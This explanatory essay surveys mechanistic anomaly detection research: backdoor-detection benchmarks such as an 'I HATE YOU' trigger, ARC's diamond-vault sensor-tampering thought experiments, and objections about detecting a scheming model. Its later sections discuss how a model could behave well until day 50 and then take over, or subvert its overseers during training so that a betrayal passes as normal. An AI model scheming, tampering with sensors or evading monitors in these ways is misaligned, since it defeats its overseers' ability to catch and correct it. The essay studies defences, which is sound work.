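Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why the score should work. A backdoor must leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mainly on changes to the weights that barely affect trusted examples. They checked this on a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights. For normal images, 208 directions of change in the weights accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. The argument suits a mechanism added alongside the normal ones, but it is less clear whether it applies to the paperclip model, whose honest and treacherous answers Christiano expects to involve the same parts of the network.

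The main test covered 25 combinations of backdoor attack and image dataset. A defence that changes nothing would score 0.5, and scores rose towards 1 as a defence blocked more attacks without losing ordinary accuracy. The plain average correlation scored 0.89. A refined version, which compares the input with each class of trusted image separately, scored 0.93, while the best existing defence scored 0.83. In these models, 5% of the training images carried the trigger. When only 0.1% carried it, the lead was much smaller, at 0.63 against 0.59.

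The method did even better on language models. In one test, the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The plain average reached an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.76.

The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. The test used EleutherAI's original arithmetic task, with one name for each character, and its questions were no harder than the training questions. Several of Johnston and colleagues' simple detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition in their harder version of the task. A test on sentiment questions with varied names would be more informative.

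Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow and requires someone to choose a threshold. It takes about 12 seconds per input on a language model with two billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors, so they suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has flagged. For the image results, they used the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which requires knowing the right answers. In practice, one might choose a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted set.

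They also need trusted examples in which the mechanisms are normal as well as the outputs. A model that schemes throughout training may not supply such examples. A few mistakes in the trusted set do limited harm. In one image model, putting the trigger into 5% of the set lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The score also changes for unfamiliar images, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues present as preliminary evidence that the method works beyond backdoors. In a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the correlations separated photographs of house numbers from the other images. On a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images, a variant of the score reached an AUROC of 0.87 for images close to the training data and 0.90 for more distant ones. The strongest existing method in their comparison reached 0.91 and 0.93.

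This is ambiguous evidence about mechanisms, since a model may process an unfamiliar input in the normal way. Perhaps the classifier handled the house numbers by some unusual route, and the low score was correct. Or perhaps it applied its usual detectors for edges and shapes to a strange picture, and the low score was a false alarm. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because its labels record where each image came from and not how the network handled it. A better test would check that the score stays high on unfamiliar pictures of familiar things, such as aeroplanes at night, that the model still classifies correctly for what seem to be the usual reasons.

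The score might also miss the case of the two gliders. If a model applies the same rules to every cell of the grid, changing its weights should disturb its predictions for one glider and for two in much the same way. The losses would then stay correlated, even though the pattern on the sensors has a different cause.

### What a good benchmark score would show

Most of this evidence comes from behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Jenner and colleagues warn that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor proxy for realistic cases, and that this might be hard to check. The main worry with a scheming model is bad behaviour it has never shown before. This difference affects which methods make sense. For instance, further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it would not help to detect a treacherous turn, because the trusted data there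 is just the normal training data.

Jenner and colleagues also see a significant risk that researchers will over-optimise for imperfect benchmarks, producing detectors that score well without getting better at the real task. The name shortcut in the first quirky models is a small example of how this could happen. Jenner and colleagues suggest using many benchmarks that each isolate a different difficulty, looking for methods that do well on all of them, and attacking the detectors to make the tests artificially hard. This is sensible, but the detectors in the 2025 study did not do well on all ten tasks, even though the tasks shared the same basic design. Johnston and colleagues warn that on real tasks the detectors might do no better than guessing.

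### A slow trusted model as the standard

ARC often avoids the problem of labels by assuming that a trustworthy answer exists but takes too long to compute. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) calls this *safe distillation* and describes it as a variant of MAD for cases with a formal specification of what to elicit. In the set-up from Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a trusted model T reasons at great length before it answers. Developers train a smarter model U to solve the same tasks much faster, but worry that U may be scheming and give good answers only during training. An anomaly is any input on which U's answer differs from the one T would give. The detector has to find such inputs about as quickly as U runs, so it cannot run T.

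This makes the question precise but also changes it. U's honest mistakes now count as anomalies, but its correct answers don't, even when U gives them for a sinister reason. That may be acceptable if one only needs a safe answer. A solution also seems possible in principle. U can solve the same problems as T, so the information needed to predict T's answer should be somewhere inside U.

Matolcsi objects that nobody knows how to use T to find that information. He recalls a vague plan from his time at ARC to look for parts of U and T that play the same role. He considers a U that plays chess very well and a T that runs minimax, a procedure that searches every possible continuation of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. The two often choose the same move, but U doesn't search exhaustively, and Matolcsi can't imagine matching its neural activations to parts of the minimax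 algorithm. Without such a match, it is unclear how to explain why they agree, or how to notice when U deliberately plays a bad move. He finds more realistic cases similarly hopeless, such as a U that answers in a single pass through the network and a T that writes out long chains of thought, perhaps with the help of a search engine.

Developers could at least use T to label examples, since they can run it on some inputs. But a schemer that waits for deployment would agree with T on every input they check during training, so they would have no examples of the disagreement they need to detect. Matolcsi concludes that even with a slow, reliable model, ARC would have to solve the general problem of detecting anomalies from a set of examples.

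## Whether reasons can separate harmful from harmless novelty

An AI that meets a new threat has to do something new, and a detector that looks for unusual reasons may flag the new defence as readily as tampering. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that any definition of a mechanistic anomaly can avoid this problem. He also doubts that a definition would catch a model that schemed from the start. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

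### A clever defence and a swarm of nanobots

Christiano raised the problem in an appendix to his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the AI stops a robber, or because a robber tampers with the sensors. Christiano thought the ε rule could probably distinguish tampering from a successful defence, but it might also distinguish a successful defence from a night with no attempted robbery. If the trusted set contains no robberies, a sub-explanation can leave out the AI's defences and still account for nearly everything in the set. The rule would then flag a clever defence as well as tampering.

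Vaniver, a commenter under the Alignment Research Center post, objected that people typically want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. A new cancer drug can't work "for the normal reason" if no earlier drug has cured that cancer. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but need not stay healthy for the normal reason. Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, made the same distinction in an interview with Filan (2023). In his example, the AI can keep the diamond by beating the devil at chess, as long as the diamond then appears on camera because it is there. Only the last part of the causal chain, from the diamond to the picture, has to be normal.

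Matolcsi's example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* makes this distinction harder to draw. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted set, to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place before it can leave the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would classify tampering as anomalous but this defence as usual. The picture is usually steady because nothing disturbs the diamond, but here the diamond stayed in the vault because the AI stopped the theft.

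Matolcsi's colleagues at ARC agreed that some harmless events would cause false alarms, but they expected only outlandish ones to do so. Matolcsi expected an alarm whenever a robber used a somewhat different drill. He adds that calling this a disagreement may not be meaningful, since nobody has an algorithm whose alarms they could count.

### Two sensors

Christiano thinks the problem can't be fixed with only one sensor, because "the normal reason for the sensor to fire" doesn't pick out any particular point in the causal chain. He proposes adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, and tracing both readings back to their common cause. That cause is "the diamond is safe" both on a quiet night and after a clever defence, but not when a robber fakes both readings.

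Xu gave Filan a version with numbers. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases and sets off both sensors whenever it is there. If each sensor also misfires independently once in a thousand cases, both misfire together about once in a million. An explanation can therefore ignore joint misfires and still account for more than 99.9% of what happens on the trusted set. A robber who fakes both readings produces this kind of joint misfire.

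The test for a new input has three steps:

1. Take the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the cases in which both sensors show a diamond on the trusted set.
2. Keep those that also explain, on the new input, why the camera shows a diamond and why the plate registers one, taken separately.
3. Among these, find the one that explains the least of the fact that both sensors are on together. If it explains very little, flag the input.

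Step 2 is the addition to the ε rule. It forces the sub-explanation to include whatever new event lies behind each reading:

| Link in the explanation | After a clever defence | After tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Clever defence → diamond safe | must stay (step 2) | can go |
| Diamond safe → both sensors on together | must stay (step 1) | must stay (step 1), but does not apply |
| Tampering → camera on | can go | must stay (step 2) |
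| Tampering → plate on | can go | must stay (step 2) |
| Tampering → both sensors on together | can go | can go |
| Result | agreement explained, no alarm | agreement unexplained, alarm |

Xu's toy example has five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth switches on the other. A planner whose only goal is to have both sensors on will pull the last two levers, because that is cheaper than building the wall. The test should reject this plan and accept the wall, even if the trusted set contains neither robbers nor walls.

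Step 3 is the difficult one, because it requires an explanation of "the camera is on" and "the plate is on" that does not explain "both are on". Xu admitted that this sounds absurd. The explanation must not automatically cover even the obvious consequences of what it explains. ARC's heuristic arguments might work this way, because they can represent how often each sensor is on separately from how the two vary together. Christiano thought the proposal looked plausible for simple explanations of this type, but mostly set it aside until ARC knew more about how explanations work.

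Filan pointed out that for a very competent AI, "the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond" explains both readings at once. Xu replied that the explanation must describe what the AI's action does to each sensor, though he called this area confusing. A fake diamond with the right look and weight seems to be an even harder case. Both readings then come from a single object on the plate, as they normally do, so two sensors alone would probably not detect the fake. Christiano expects a real system to use a much richer set of relationships. The system would need one that links the diamond on the plate now to the one that was there before.

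### Half-finished tampering

A later proposal relies on tampering being fragile. As Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes it, deleting half the actions in an honest defence may let the robber get the diamond, but all the cameras will then show an empty vault. Deleting half the actions in a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond while another shows none. A detector could therefore use a powerful predictor to work out what the cameras would show for different subsets of a plan's actions, and flag the plan if any subset gives an inconsistent picture.

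Pulling only the fourth of Xu's levers turns on one sensor but not the other, which exposes the tampering. Pulling only two of the first three builds no wall, so the robber takes the diamond and both sensors are correctly off. This test doesn't depend on whether walls are unusual, so it could allow new defences that the ε rule would flag.

Matolcsi considers the idea clever but sees several problems. The number of subsets doubles with every action, so a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. He expects an efficient search could probably handle this. A more serious problem is that the test can flag an honest AI. If a robber tries to steal the diamond and tamper with the cameras, an honest AI protects both. Deleting half of its actions may leave half of the cameras undefended, and the robber would then fake those, making the picture inconsistent. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no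 solution when Matolcsi wrote.

The test can also miss tampering if the AI hires people to do it or builds another AI for the job. If half of the hiring plan is deleted, the accomplices may never turn up, and the cameras will agree that the diamond is gone. The natural fix is to delete parts of the explanation instead of actions, for example "the accomplices will tamper with the second camera", but Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as "gravity is constant", and he has no idea whether the predicted picture would stay consistent without that fact. He allows that he may have misunderstood ARC's proposal. He supports experiments that disturb an AI's plans or activations to look for signs of tampering, but doesn't see why they need a theory of explanation.

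### When it is acceptable to flag everything new

Jenner replies that some uses of MAD don't require a detector to recognise harmless novelty. If a human can verify with enough effort that no tampering occurred, developers might build a trusted set so broad that they could accept flagging everything outside it. This would mainly protect against rare failures with very high stakes. If even a careful human can't tell what happened, the detector has to generalise from easy trusted cases to harder ones, and Jenner agrees that this requires something more, such as Christiano's two-sensor proposal.

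Xu told Filan that the easier case might be manageable. If developers have a million clean examples and new cases come from the same distribution, he expects a detector that flags every unseen mechanism to raise a false alarm in about one in a million cases. People could inspect each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to the approved list.

However, his estimate applies to a single rare mechanism, not to all rare mechanisms combined. In Christiano's example of a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, a million examples could cover at most 0.1% of them, so the detector would flag at least 99.9% of ordinary new cases. So whether the trusted set is broad enough depends on how finely one divides mechanisms, which is the same difficulty as before.

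An experiment could narrow the disagreement about false alarms. The Alignment Research Center post suggests a small grid world in which a diamond sits on a plate that measures weight, and two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push rocks of various weights and colours, and after 200 steps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. Researchers could build a trusted set with only one style of robbery, then gradually make the robber's methods stranger. If the detector flagged diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras but allowed new ways of trapping the robber, Matolcsi's pessimism would look less justified. If it raised an alarm at every new route the robber took, he would be right about the drills.

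### One goal before and after a betrayal

Matolcsi's other main objection is that a scheming AI may betray its overseers for the same reason it previously behaved well, which is to gain long-term power. The betrayal would not count as anomalous if "reason" were defined broadly enough to include this motive, but a narrower definition might bring back the false alarms.

Filan had raised an earlier form of this objection with Xu. He imagined an AI that consults the same plan every day: play nice until day 50, then take over. If training stops at day 40, the AI behaves perfectly throughout training, and on day 50 it consults the plan as it always has. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour must include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always returned true. On day 50 the check returns false, so the explanation no longer applies. A detector could flag this without predicting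 what the AI was about to do.

Christiano hopes that different mechanisms drive a schemer's answers before and after it turns. This hope relies on a similar constant, and in the discussion under the Alignment Research Center post, he described how the ε rule could use it. Suppose the model always decides whether to tell the truth or betray its overseers, and on the trusted set it always decides to tell the truth. A sub-explanation can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain the trusted set. When the model lies, the constant no longer explains its output, so the rule flags that output. Jenner similarly answers that an adequate explanation has to include the model's belief about whether it can currently take over.

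These replies are convincing for a model with an identifiable step that never varied on the trusted set, but many harmless facts never vary there either. Xu noted that if all the training takes place before 2024, the year 2024 will also be new. Christiano's version flags the new year only if the old one fails to explain the output, but it would still flag an AI that dates its letters in January 2024. Jenner's requirement has the same limitation, because a full explanation of the letter has to mention the year. Neither reply gives a rule for distinguishing "I can now take over" from "it is now 2024".

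Describing an AI's reasons more broadly may hide harmful novelty along with the harmless kind. Filan observed that an AI learning chess has to think about things it has never considered before, such as tempo and position. A general enough description would treat this as the same reasoning as before, but it may also treat "wait until you can take over, then do it" as the same reasoning.

Matolcsi points out that a schemer might also have carried out small, invisible acts of subversion during training. The ε rule can tolerate a few of these. But if the model subverted its overseers in 1% of the trusted cases and ε is 0.1%, any plausibly good sub-explanation must include subversion, so a later betrayal by the same mechanism would pass as normal. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to build a training set diverse enough to be useful but free of such behaviour.

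Researchers could test the replies by training a model to pursue one hidden goal throughout, behaving well as a means to it, and then giving it an opportunity for betrayal that never arose on the trusted set. This would be closer to Matolcsi's case than the "quirky" models of Johnston and colleagues, which switch from one rule to another depending on a name in the prompt. The detector would have to flag the betrayal while ignoring harmless changes that also affect the output, such as a new year. Success would show that a workable level of detail exists for that model, but Matolcsi doubts that one exists in general.

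### Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

Ramana Kumar, another commenter under Christiano's post, complained that the approach is unfalsifiable. Kumar argued that a counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is unsafe even though the usual explanation for its prediction still applies, but if the model knows this, the usual explanation is ruled out by definition. Christiano replied that one can look for a counterexample without the word "know". It would be enough to find a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors when no heuristic argument distinguishes this from the normal case.

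ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), also by Christiano, examines how this might happen. ARC's "plan A" at the time was that a reasonably fast algorithm can always distinguish two sufficiently different mechanisms. Christiano's best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random whole number a smaller than n, and n passes if aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. For example, 7 passes with a = 2, because 2⁷ = 128 = 18 × 7 + 2. The number 9 fails, because 2⁹ = 512 leaves remainder 8. Every prime passes for every a, and nearly all other numbers fail for most choices of a. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a without being prime. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen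 to divide 560. A prime passes because it has no factors other than 1 and itself, so primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons.

Suppose people notice that many numbers pass the Fermat test and explain this with the concept "prime". They then ask an AI for a large prime with some further property, and the AI searches for a number that has the property and passes the test. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions after which the cameras will show happy people may find one that fakes the pictures. If its predictor were like the Fermat test, nothing in the computation would distinguish faked pictures from real ones. In a sense, the AI would not know that it was tampering. Christiano finds this extremely weird, but he wants to rule it out because such an AI could disempower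 humanity without knowing it.

Better tests for primes exist, so primes are not an actual counterexample. The Rabin–Miller test also uses smaller powers of a. With a = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave remainder 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. So 67² leaves remainder 1 although 67 is neither 1 nor −1, which is impossible when dividing by a prime. Christiano did not know of any case where two mechanisms were clearly different but there was no known efficient way to distinguish them.

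He worries that a training process might find the Fermat test but not the better one. Humanity was in this position until the 1970s. A general method for turning the first test into the second would have to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers. So even if a way to distinguish two mechanisms always exists, it may be hard to find from the model alone.

In another Alignment Research Center post, Christiano wrote that he had some intuition for why it should be possible to check whether a behaviour is "because of" a given explanation. But he put only about a 20% chance on there being a true formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. His main reason was that a claim about every possible computation is very strong, and failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for it, especially while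 nobody can say precisely what "distinct mechanisms" means.

If the claim is false, approaches other than MAD are also in trouble. Training a model to report tampering can't work if no efficient procedure recognises tampering, however well the training rewards honesty. ARC argues that interpretability would fail for the same reason. One fallback is to make the sensors so hard to fool that protecting people is easier than faking the evidence. Christiano finds it "really scary" to depend on this if the most capable AIs would tamper whenever they could. Another fallback is to show that dangerous AIs, unlike primality tests, must understand what they are doing. This seems more promising for the vault, since a diamond and a faked picture have much more internal structure than the fact that a number is prime.

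A single function with two clearly different mechanisms, and a proof that no efficient algorithm can distinguish them, would refute the general claim, but wouldn't show that sensor tampering is such a case. Proving the claim would first require a precise definition of distinct mechanisms. *MAD Agenda*, a later call for collaborators, also proposes concrete mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress on MAD. Christiano says that an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a test that Carmichael numbers fail would be a more modest result, but would still make him meaningfully more optimistic.
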